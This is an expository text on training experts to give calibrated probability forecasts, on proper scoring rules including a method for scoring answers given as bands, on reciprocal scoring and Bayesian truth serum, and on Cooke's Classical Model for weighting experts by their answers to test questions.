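The Good Judgment Project tested its training on far more people. It randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and the training took at most an hour. The table shows Chang and colleagues' results for people working alone who answered more than 30 questions in a year. The scores use the original version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so on yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as in the version used so far.

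| Tournament | Forecasters | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 384 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 399 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 213 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 233 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The first year has a range because the project tested two modules, one on probability and one on building scenarios. The benefit was statistically significant in all four years. Leaving out less active forecasters could distort the comparison if training affected who stayed active. However, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) also reports a benefit in the first two years, in a larger sample that included people working in teams.

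Each tournament lasted eight to ten months, and the trained forecasters were still ahead at the end. However, they could reread the training material at any time, and the project revised the module over the years. The results therefore support a benefit lasting most of a year, but they don't show that one hour of training still helps after four years.

Practice explains a small part of the improvement. Trained forecasters updated their forecasts more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in 2013–14, compared with 1.9 for the untrained group. Chang and colleagues found that this difference accounted for a statistically significant part of the training effect in two of the four years, roughly a sixth in one and a quarter in the other. Even that part may not reflect greater skill, because frequent updates also let forecasters use more recent news.

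A previous year in the tournament did little to improve the forecasts of people without training. In 2012–13, untrained newcomers and untrained returning forecasters both averaged 0.39, although the returning group had seen their own scores and rankings for a year. The comparison is slightly unfair to the returning group because the project had moved its best 2% of forecasters into separate teams. Still, the result suggests that experience and an overall score aren't enough to teach people to forecast well.

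### Better judgment or lower confidence?

Mellers and colleagues separated calibration from resolution in the first two years. Training improved both, but in each year the evidence was much stronger for resolution (p < 0.001) than for calibration (p just under 0.05). Using base rates and making better use of evidence can help people tell likely events from unlikely ones in a way that just telling them to be less confident can't, because moving every answer closer to 50% leaves their order unchanged.

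Lower confidence can improve an overconfident group's score. Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a short briefing before they answered, while another 643 received none. The briefing, which people spent an average of two minutes reading, showed how overconfident earlier groups had been and explained that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. The briefed officials' answers were an average of 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 for the others. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and lower certainty accounted for 91% of the improvement. The briefed group still did worse than someone who answered 50% to everything, and Friedman did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the survey.

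The same advice can worsen the calibration of people who are already too cautious. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the populations of various cities, and answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and even more so afterwards, because their accuracy fell from 80% to 76% but their confidence fell further. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

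Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught analysts to be less confident, whether or not they needed to be. This is plausible, although the study had no control group. An organiser should therefore check whether a group tends to be overconfident or underconfident before trying to correct it.

### From trivia to forecasts, and from months to decades

Overconfidence about facts seems to extend to forecasts. The officials in Friedman's study were, if anything, more overconfident about future events than about current facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder. Factual questions are therefore a reasonable way to detect overconfidence, but this finding does not show that correcting it on facts also corrects it in forecasts.

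In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) tested training on 153 business students, who then made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory, and their result depends on matching similar students in the analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the Good Judgment Project's experiments. The project's experiments taught people about forecasting and then tested them on forecasts, so they provide little evidence about trivia.

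Questions in the first two tournaments stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Among people working alone in the first year, the untrained averaged a score of 0.44 in a question's first week and 0.31 in its last, while the trained averaged 0.40 and 0.29 (lower is better). Training therefore helped at least as much when the answer was further away, but the tournaments tested this only over months. An expert estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100 will get no feedback in time to learn from it, and experts may disagree about which past events provide a base rate.

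Calibration can also be the wrong standard for a set of related questions. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance to each of ten harms from AI, and believes that all ten depend on whether researchers solve one technical problem. She expects all of the harms or none of them to happen, not three in ten, even though every 30% is honest. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that without feedback, people should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they consider the events independent. They suggest that efforts to train calibration may be misplaced. The tournament results show that this is too pessimistic for varied questions that resolve within months, but it is a serious objection for linked questions about the distant future.

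### Does training justify a finer scale?

Chang and colleagues left open whether trained forecasters make finer distinctions than untrained ones. The study of rounding in the same tournament offers some evidence that they do, because trained forecasters needed more bands to preserve their accuracy. Free numeric answers are therefore better suited to a group that has done a reasoning module than to one that has not.

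Asking untrained people for numbers may make them more overconfident. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found this effect in experiments with national security professionals, especially among those who were least accurate. Coarser formats don't reliably fix the problem. In a later survey by Friedman, some officials answered in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) tested a procedure that put less emphasis on numbers and more on comparing how well people knew different answers, but it barely changed their overconfidence.

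The two-minute briefing improved the officials' average score by about 6%, while rounding the tournament forecasts into seven well-placed bands worsened their score by less than 1%. The people and questions differed, so this is a loose comparison. But if an organiser expects overconfidence and the probabilities are not very small, a briefing will probably help more than a finer scale.

### A 20-minute warm-up

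A full warm-up suits a workshop or a panel that will answer repeatedly. In a one-off online survey, 20 minutes of practice could take longer than the survey and lead busy experts to drop out, so a two-minute briefing is more realistic. Friedman's survey and individual feedback took roughly 20 minutes per group, so the following plan seems feasible.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Read what calibration means and how earlier groups performed |
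| 2–9 | Give the probability that each of 20 statements about the field is true |
| 9–13 | Study the feedback table, then write down what might explain the two worst misses |
| 13–18 | Judge 15 new statements |
| 18–20 | Compare the second table with the first, and read a warning about rare events |

About half of the statements should be false. The organiser should also write each statement in two opposite forms and show each form to a random half of the group. Friedman did this with pairs such as "Boko Haram has killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010" and its reverse. The average probabilities for the two forms should add up to about 100%, but they came to 110% because people leaned towards believing whichever statement they saw. Showing experts this result may encourage them to consider the opposite of a claim before they answer.

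The table below shows the feedback an invented expert would get after the first 20 statements. A 10% answer counts as 90% confidence that the statement is false.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Expected number right | Actual number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–64% | 6 | 55% | 3.3 | 3 |
| 65–84% | 6 | 75% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 85–100% | 8 | 95% | 7.6 | 5 |
| **All** | **20** | **77%** | **15.4** | **12** |

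Her main problem is in the 85–100% row. If she were calibrated, she would have less than a 1% chance of getting five or fewer of those eight answers right. Luck could easily explain the other two rows. Small gaps remain hard to interpret even after much more practice. *Takeaways from calibration training* reports that one blogger was right on 75% of 63 answers given at 80% confidence, a result that a perfectly calibrated person could easily get. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees answered 200 questions before their first feedback, so a 20-question warm-up may teach less than their training did.

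The warning about rare events matters most before a survey on catastrophes. If an expert moved all her answers towards 50% by the same proportion as Friedman's briefing did on average, a 2% estimate would become nearly 11%. That could be a good correction for true-or-false statements, but it would be badly wrong for an event that really has a 2% chance. The warm-up also cannot teach her how to use very low probabilities. If events she rates at 1% happen 5% of the time, she would need to judge about 59 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing even one happen.

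The organiser should therefore tell experts to use the feedback to question their confidence, not to raise every low estimate. Giving the warm-up to a random half of the respondents would show how much it changes answers to the main questions, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

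## Scoring rules, and how to score an answer given as a band

Feedback in a practice session has no consequences for the expert. Once an organiser pays or ranks experts by their scores, the experts have a reason to give whichever answer they expect to score best, even if they believe something else. A proper scoring rule removes this conflict, because people expect their best score when they report what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if no other report has an equally good expected score (van Lenthe, 1993, *A blueprint of ELI*).

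### Why the Brier and logarithmic scores are proper

A score can look reasonable without being proper. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, give the example of the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). An expert who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 if she reports 30%, but only 0.30 if she reports 0%. Under this rule, experts do best to report 0% if their belief is below 50% and 100% if it is above.

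Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, solves the problem. The formula for the cost of recording a midpoint works for any report. If the expert believes *p* and reports *r*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)²

Her report affects only the second term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so she gets the lowest expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is 30%, her expected score is 0.21 when she reports 30% and 0.30 when she reports 0%.

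Under the logarithmic score, she expects a penalty of −*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). The slope of this penalty as *r* changes is

(*r* − *p*) / (*r*(1 − *r*))

The slope is negative when *r* is below *p* and positive when *r* is above *p*, so the penalty is lowest when the report *r* equals *p*.

The two scores differ most in how they treat extreme answers. The table shows each score's penalty when an event that someone called unlikely happens.

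| Stated probability | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score is almost the same for forecasts of 1% and 0.01%, whereas the logarithmic penalty for an event that happens grows by 2.3 nats with every tenfold drop in the probability assigned to it. For this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for questions about human extinction. A forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which later forecasts can't offset as they can a Brier penalty.

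To keep one answer from ruining someone's total, organisers should limit the answers rather than the penalty. If they treat every answer below 0.1% as 0.1%, the score stays proper, though people no longer have a reason to prefer 0.1% to anything lower, or the reverse. If they instead cap the penalty at 6.9 nats, anyone who believes the probability is less than about 0.27% does best to report 0%, because lowering an answer below 0.1% doesn't increase the penalty if the event happens and reduces it if the event doesn't.

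It is better to collect honest forecasts and let policymakers weigh underestimates against overestimates afterwards, as Karger and colleagues prefer. Some scholars argue that the score itself should punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. But if an organiser multiplied the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happened, an expert who believed the probability was 2% would do best to report 17%. A policymaker who saw 17% couldn't tell whether the expert was worried or was responding to the score.

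### How midpoints distort the choice of band

If an organiser applies the Brier score to the midpoint of each ticked band, an expert does best to tick the band whose midpoint is nearest to her belief, which may not be the band that contains it. The two lowest midpoints on the example scale are 2.5% and 12.5%, so the best answer switches at 7.5%, although the edge between the bands is at 5%. An expert who believes the probability is 6% does better to tick "under 5%", with an expected score of 0.0576, than the correct band, 5–20%, with an expected score of 0.0606 (lower is better).

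| Band edge | Where the best answer switches | Beliefs affected | Band that scores best for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 5–7.5% | Under 5% |
| 20% | 21.25% | 20–21.25% | 5–20% |
| 40% | 40% | None | |
| 60% | 60% | None | |
| 80% | 78.75% | 78.75–80% | 80–95% |
| 95% | 92.5% | 92.5–95% | Above 95% |

All four distortions push answers towards 0% or 100%, because the bands get narrower towards the ends of the scale. Mitchell and Ferro prove that scoring midpoints with the Brier score is proper only if all the bands have the same width. Equal widths aren't enough to make the logarithmic score proper. With seven equal bands, the lowest two bands meet at 14.3%, but the expert's best answer switches from one to the other at 13.2%.

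### Scoring the edges instead

A different rule removes the distortion. The organiser starts each answer's score at zero. For every edge *e* below the ticked band, the organiser adds (outcome − *e*), where the outcome is coded 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. Higher totals are better.

Each edge works like a small bet. Passing the 5% edge wins 0.95 if the event happens and loses 0.05 if it doesn't, which is a fair bet for someone who believes the probability is exactly 5%. An expert with belief *p* expects to gain *p* − *e* from passing an edge at *e*, which is positive for edges below her belief and negative for edges above it. She maximizes her expected total by passing exactly the edges below *p*, which means ticking the band that contains her belief.

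The table applies the rule to an expert who believes 6%.

| Band ticked | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **5–20%** | **0.95** | **−0.05** | **0.01** |
| 20–40% | 1.75 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| 40–60% | 2.35 | −0.65 | −0.47 |
| 60–80% | 2.75 | −1.25 | −1.01 |
| 80–95% | 2.95 | −2.05 | −1.75 |
| Above 95% | 3.00 | −3.00 | −2.64 |

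Mitchell and Ferro show that every strictly proper score for bands consists of bets like these, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome. The organiser can give each edge any positive weight. One choice of weights produces a simple formula, in which lower scores are better:

(outcome − lower edge) × (outcome − upper edge)

This equals the Brier score at the midpoint minus the square of half the band's width. The subtraction cancels the advantage that midpoint scoring gives to narrow bands. The expert who believes the probability is 6% now expects a better (lower) score for the correct band, 5–20%, than for "under 5%" (0.0550 against 0.0570). This version suits published results because it stays close to the ordinary Brier score, while the version with separate bets is easier to explain to experts.

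Weights matter more on a scale for very small probabilities, where equally weighted bets give people little reason to choose carefully. An expert who thinks an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening expects to gain only 0.0007 points from passing an edge at 1 in 3,000. If the organiser divides each bet by its edge, she expects to gain 2 points from that edge. But if the event happened, she would gain 2,999 points from that edge alone, so luck would dominate the totals unless there were a great many questions.

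*Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (Lambert and Shoham, 2009) studies a more general problem, of which bands are one case. A respondent must pick exactly one answer about an uncertain event and is paid according to that answer and the outcome. Lambert and Shoham work out when such payments can make honesty the best choice, and what those payments look like.

No payment rule can reward honest answers to the question "Is your probability extreme (under 10% or over 90%) or moderate?" For a yes-or-no event, the expected payment for any answer changes in a straight line as the respondent's belief goes from 0% to 100%. If "extreme" pays better than "moderate" at both 5% and 95%, it must also pay better at every belief in between, including those for which "moderate" is the honest answer. Bands avoid this problem because each covers a single unbroken range.

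Mitchell and Ferro estimated how much the midpoint distortion would matter for rain forecasts from Britain's Met Office and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. They treated each precise forecast as the forecaster's belief, then worked out which band would give the best expected midpoint score. That band did not contain the precise forecast in about 5% of the forecasts made 12 hours ahead for Heathrow Airport and 11.5% of those for Perth Airport. Across most sites and lead times, the figure was between 0% and 15%, and the wrong band was always next to the right one.

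The distortion barely changed the measured skill of the forecasts. Analysts who score old banded answers at their midpoints are therefore unlikely to make large errors, provided the respondents were not trying to game the scoring rule. But when experts know how they will be scored, an organiser should score with the band edges instead, because a shift from 6% to "under 5%" could matter a great deal for a question about catastrophe.

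### What scores and payments do in practice

With a proper score, people who understand the score and care about the result can expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. There is much less evidence that it makes them more accurate. van Lenthe describes a 1982 experiment by Gregory Fischer in which participants' pay depended on the logarithmic score. They gave fewer answers of 0%, which improved their logarithmic scores, but no other measure of quality improved. They seem to have learnt to avoid the worst penalty without learning more about the questions. Similarly, in the Good Judgment Project, untrained forecasters improved little after a year of seeing their scores.

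Explaining the payments in detail can make answers less honest. In 2022, David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson reported experiments with a payment rule that in theory makes honesty the best strategy whatever a person's attitude to risk. Participants who received information about the incentives gave less truthful answers, which tended towards the middle of the scale. It may be safer to tell experts that honest answers give them the best chance of a high score, and to make the formula available to anyone who wants it.

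*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) suggests sometimes giving up properness for a score that people find intuitive. This is reasonable for practice questions if the score helps people learn, but harder to justify for the main survey, where the organiser wants to use the answers.

Risk aversion can also inflate the low probabilities that surveys about catastrophe try to measure. Suppose an expert receives $100 × (1 − Brier score), and her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. If she believes 10%, reporting 10% pays her $99 when the event doesn't happen but only $19 when it does. Reporting a higher probability makes the two payments more equal, and her best answer is about 17%. If she believes 1%, her best answer is about 3.6%.

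One remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. The expert wins $100 with probability 1 − Brier score, so every answer leads to either $100 or nothing. She can only improve her chance of winning, and honesty does that best. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, extends the idea to questions that ask for a value. Suppose an expert says inflation is 90% likely to stay below 6%. The organiser draws a rate at random:

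- If the rate is above 6%, she wins the prize if inflation stays below that rate.
- If the rate is 6% or lower, she wins the prize with a 90% chance.

An answer that is too low or too high will sometimes give her the worse of these two gambles.

Lottery payments still rely on people taking probabilities at face value. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* points out that some people give probabilities too much or too little weight when they choose between gambles. To recover a person's true beliefs, an organiser would need to know how that person weights probabilities.

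Prizes that go only to the winner create a stronger incentive to exaggerate. Suppose all the contestants believe an event has an 80% chance, and everyone else reports 80%. A contestant who does the same can only tie. Reporting 100% instead worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20, but gives her an 80% chance of winning outright.

A winner-only prize may also go to someone other than the most accurate contestant, even when everyone is honest. Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same scores, while some of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the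 right direction on most questions.

When Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, the better ones won more often, though still less often than one might expect. The simulations also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, whereas real contestants read the same news and often make the same mistakes. Real rankings partly reflect skill, since superforecasters stayed accurate in later years. An organiser should still pay all contestants according to their own scores, and use far more than 100 questions before calling anyone the best.

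### When the outcome is too late, or nobody is left to pay

These payments only work if the organiser learns the outcome soon enough. At 5% interest, $100 paid in 75 years is worth less than $3 today, which is too little to motivate careful thought.

Extinction is a worse case, because if it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, a reported probability of *r* receives a Brier penalty of *r*², which is lowest at *r* = 0. An expert who cared only about her score would therefore report 0% whatever she believed. Because of this problem, researchers have looked for ways to score answers against other people's answers, which are available immediately.

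### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say. Karger and colleagues describe the method as follows:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and randomly divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Each team studies the question, and its members give their own forecasts.
3. Each forecaster also predicts the other team's median forecast.
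4. The organiser compares the predictions with the actual medians, and pays more for smaller squared errors.

If a forecaster thinks the other team is skilled, careful and unbiased, her best guess at its conclusion is the one she reaches through her own careful work. She also gets feedback within days, even on a question about the next century.

Experts could all agree on an answer that took little thought. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If the organiser pays for agreement, none of them gains by giving a different answer from the others. Peer prediction is a family of methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to others'. In experiments on these methods, participants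 settled on answers that paid well but contained no information, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington.

Karger and colleagues argue that the lazy agreements break down if everyone believes that at least one person will do the work and that careful work leads to the same answer. To make this belief reasonable, they keep team membership anonymous, monitor the discussions and recruit superforecasters, who have reputations to protect. Large teams also give people a reason to use obscure evidence. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

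The method may still reward conformity. In the mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, and reports a weighted average:

report = (1 − *w*) × her own estimate + *w* × the answer she expects from others

Here *w* is the share of weight she puts on the prize. If she expects others to reach the same estimate, *w* makes no difference. But if she believes a risk is 10%, expects the others to say 3%, and has a *w* of 0.8, she will report 4.4%. A well-known published estimate could have this effect on a whole group, because each member may expect the others to stay close to it.

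Asking for her own forecast separately lets her record the 10%, and a large gap between her two answers shows the organiser that she disagrees with her peers. But the prize rewards only her prediction of the others, so she has less reason to work hard on her own forecast.

In a 2021 study, Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock tested the method on questions with known outcomes. They report that forecasters who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate as those who predicted the events directly. This is encouraging for short-term questions, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later adopted the method. No one knows whether it works as well over decades. The researchers also accept that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. Dividing people at random doesn't help with this, since both teams come from the same pool and are likely to have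 the same blind spots.

### Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that rewards answers for being more common than people predicted, instead of rewarding the most common answer. Each respondent picks an answer and estimates what percentage of the others will pick each option. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ typical predicted share)

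where the typical predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. The table shows invented results for a question about a catastrophe.

| Answer | Actual share | Typical predicted share | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 50% | 58% | −0.15 |
| 5–20% | 35% | 24% | 0.38 |
| Above 20% | 15% | 14% | 0.07 |

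"Under 5%" is the most popular answer but scores worst, because people expected it to be even more popular.

Experts can expect a higher score for honest answers because their own opinions give them some evidence about what others think. Suppose all the experts start out believing that the share of experts in the 5–20% camp is equally likely to be 30% or 50%. An expert who finds herself in that camp should raise her estimate of its size from 40% to 42.5%, while an expert outside it should lower his to 38.3%. The typical prediction will fall between the two, so she expects her camp to be larger than people predict. If everyone else is honest, she expects a score of about 0.03 for an honest answer and −0.05 for claiming to be outside the camp. Honesty has the higher expected score even though she thinks her camp is probably a minority, which is how Prelec answers the objection that the method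 rewards conformity.

Tests of the method so far have mostly measured honesty. Researchers asked people which items they recognised from a set of brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were invented. People whose pay depended on the method claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they had a competing incentive to exaggerate. Morgan Frank and colleagues found in 2017 that the method also improved honesty in large online surveys where they knew what distribution of answers to expect from honest people. These results don't show that the method produces better forecasts, because an expert who hasn't thought much about AI can honestly report a poor estimate.

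The theory also requires many respondents who start from similar assumptions and believe that everyone else is answering honestly. Researchers in rival camps may not share those assumptions. A camp could also manipulate the score by secretly agreeing to tick "above 95%", which would make that answer surprisingly common.

*Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) offers an alternative in which respondents answer the main question and then do a second task, such as predicting how others answered. Each respondent's pay depends on how well she does on the second task and how well the people who gave the same main answer do. A respondent who trusts her own predictions will expect people who share her opinion to make similar ones, so she has a reason to give her real opinion and be matched with them. Like Bayesian truth serum, the method rewards honesty, and experts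 who sincerely share a mistake would lose nothing.

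## Checking experts' calibration with test questions

Comparing experts with one another can't reveal a mistake they all share. To find one, an organiser has to add test questions, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will, and compare the experts' probabilities with what happened. A check has four steps:

1. Choose test questions close to the target subject.
2. Collect the answers in the same format as the main survey.
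3. Compare the answers with the outcomes.
4. Use the result: publish it, give the experts feedback, or give more weight to those who did well.

The organiser should settle the fourth step before seeing any answers, because someone who knows which experts did well can tell which use of the results would favour a particular conclusion. The format of the test questions matters because people can be overconfident in one format and underconfident in another. The Canadian intelligence analysts were overconfident when giving ranges and underconfident on true-or-false questions.

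A good test question has an answer that an expert doesn't know exactly but can narrow down. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study that asked experts which sources cause foodborne illness, combined questions about existing data with questions about future measurements. The questions covered a range of topics because the experts had different backgrounds. O'Hagan warns in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that researchers who pick facts from reference books may unconsciously choose surprising ones, which makes careful people look overconfident. Drawing the questions at random from a list, such as a register of dam inspections, avoids this.

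### Does the share fall inside the band?

When a calibrated expert places events in a band, the share that happen should fall somewhere inside that band, apart from chance variation. The share doesn't have to match one exact rate, because a band covers many probabilities.

Suppose an expert places 30 events in the 60–80% band, and 12 of them happen. That is 40%, well below the band. To give her the benefit of the doubt, assume that she believed 60% every time and was right. If the events are independent, the chance of 12 or fewer is

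Σ C(30, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(30 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 12, ≈ 0.02

Higher probabilities within the band would make so few events even less likely. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and she was probably overconfident.

The same calculation at the upper edge shows when too many events have happened. If the organiser allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at each edge, any count from 13 to 28 passes, so the check is quite loose even with 30 events and much weaker with fewer. The table shows how often it would detect an expert whose "60–80%" events actually happen 40% of the time.

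| Events in the band | Fails low if this many or fewer happen | Chance of failing low at a true rate of 60% | Chance of failing low at a true rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | 2 | 1% | 17% |
| 30 | 12 | 2% | 58% |
| 100 | 49 | 2% | 97% |

With five or ten events in a band, the check can't fail at the upper edge, because it is fairly likely that they would all happen even if the true rate were 80%. Ten test questions spread over the example scale would put only one or two in each band.

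Because the example scale is symmetrical, an organiser can pool opposite bands by treating "20–40% likely to happen" as "60–80% likely not to happen". This roughly doubles the answers in each group, but it can hide a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high. If events rated 20–40% happen 10% of the time and events rated 60–80% happen 50% of the time, an even mix of the two gives a pooled share of 70%, which looks perfect because it is the midpoint of the 60–80% band.

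Testing many bands and many people also produces false alarms. If a calibrated expert has a 2% chance of failing each of seven bands by luck, they have a 13% chance of failing at least one. In a panel of 20 calibrated experts, two or three would probably fail at least one band.

In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) measure calibration with the Brier score's penalty for miscalibration. Luck alone can make this penalty positive. For ten events to which an expert correctly gives 70%, it averages 0.7 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.021, not far below Cara's penalty of 0.0275, which came from real miscalibration. Hanea and colleagues say that checking event probabilities takes many more test questions than checking quantiles, and that organisers often leave such questions out to spare the experts the work.

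A good Brier score can't replace a calibration check. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) compare two invented forecasters who each predict rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95% on 100 days. For the first, it rains exactly as often as she says. For the second, it rains on 1% of days when he gives a probability below 50%, and on 99% of days when he gives one above. He is badly calibrated, but his Brier score is about 0.09 and hers is 0.17, where lower is better, because his resolution is so much better. Nane and Cooke take this as a reason not to rank experts by such scores, though his forecasts would still be useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

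### Cooke's Classical Model

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, set out in 1991, is the best-known system for weighting experts by their answers to test questions. It applies to quantities, such as the number of cases of a disease. For each test question, the expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is calibrated, the expected shares of true values in these intervals are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

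With *N* test questions, the model compares the actual shares *s* with the expected shares *p*:

statistic = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The statistic is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. An interval with no true values adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is the statistic's p-value, meaning the chance that a calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large. Analysts calculate it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

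Suppose an expert named Dana answers 20 test questions, and the shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Eight true values have fallen outside her 90% ranges, when we would expect two. The statistic is

40 × (2 × 0.2 × ln 4 + 2 × 0.3 × ln(2/3)) = 40 × 0.311 = 12.4

and the p-value is about 0.006. The table shows how quickly the score falls as more true values land outside the ranges, split evenly between the two ends.

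| True values outside the 90% ranges | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 8 of 20 | 12.4 | 0.006 |

The score also depends on the number of questions. With the same shares on only ten questions, Dana would score 0.10, so scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable. Studies typically use 8 to 15 test questions, according to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that the chi-square approximation is poor for so few questions, and that the test can detect only large differences between experts.

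An expert could pass by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this interval's width that each of the expert's four intervals covers, her information score is

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

averaged over the questions. Suppose the full interval runs from 0 to 100. Dana's quantiles are 40, 50 and 60, which gives 1.15. Another expert, Erik, answers 30, 50 and 70, which gives 0.55.

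An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If those information scores are typical, and four of Erik's 20 ranges missed the true value, Erik's product is 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34 and Dana's is 0.006 × 1.15 = 0.007, so Erik gets 98% of the weight. Calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands and information scores by much less, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

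The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

Most experts do badly on these tests. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 studies and found that 75% of them were below 0.05. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, and the highest scorer received 98% of the weight.

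Some of the poor results may come from asking about the tails of a distribution. O'Hagan asked course participants how long a drive to Heathrow Airport might take. One group first gave a time they were 95% sure they wouldn't exceed, and another first gave a time they were "almost sure" they wouldn't exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small experiment, but if people treat 95% as a synonym for "very likely", the model tests them on a distinction they don't make. In SHELF, a method O'Hagan helped develop, experts give quartiles or thirds instead. They answer no test questions, and they agree on a distribution after a discussion.

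### Do performance weights improve forecasts?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the model's performance weights, which are based on experts' answers to test questions, with equal weights in 33 studies. The performance weights scored better in 32 of them, but on the same questions used to set the weights. A fair test needs new questions, and organisers rarely learn the true values of the quantities that interest them most.

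Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecast, averaging over every way of dividing the questions. The score was calibration multiplied by information. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. They scored higher because their distributions were about twice as informative, but their average calibration score was about 75% of that for equal weights. An organiser who mainly fears missing an extreme outcome could reasonably prefer equal weights.

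Earlier tests had mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, used the others to weight the experts, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage when they analyzed 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

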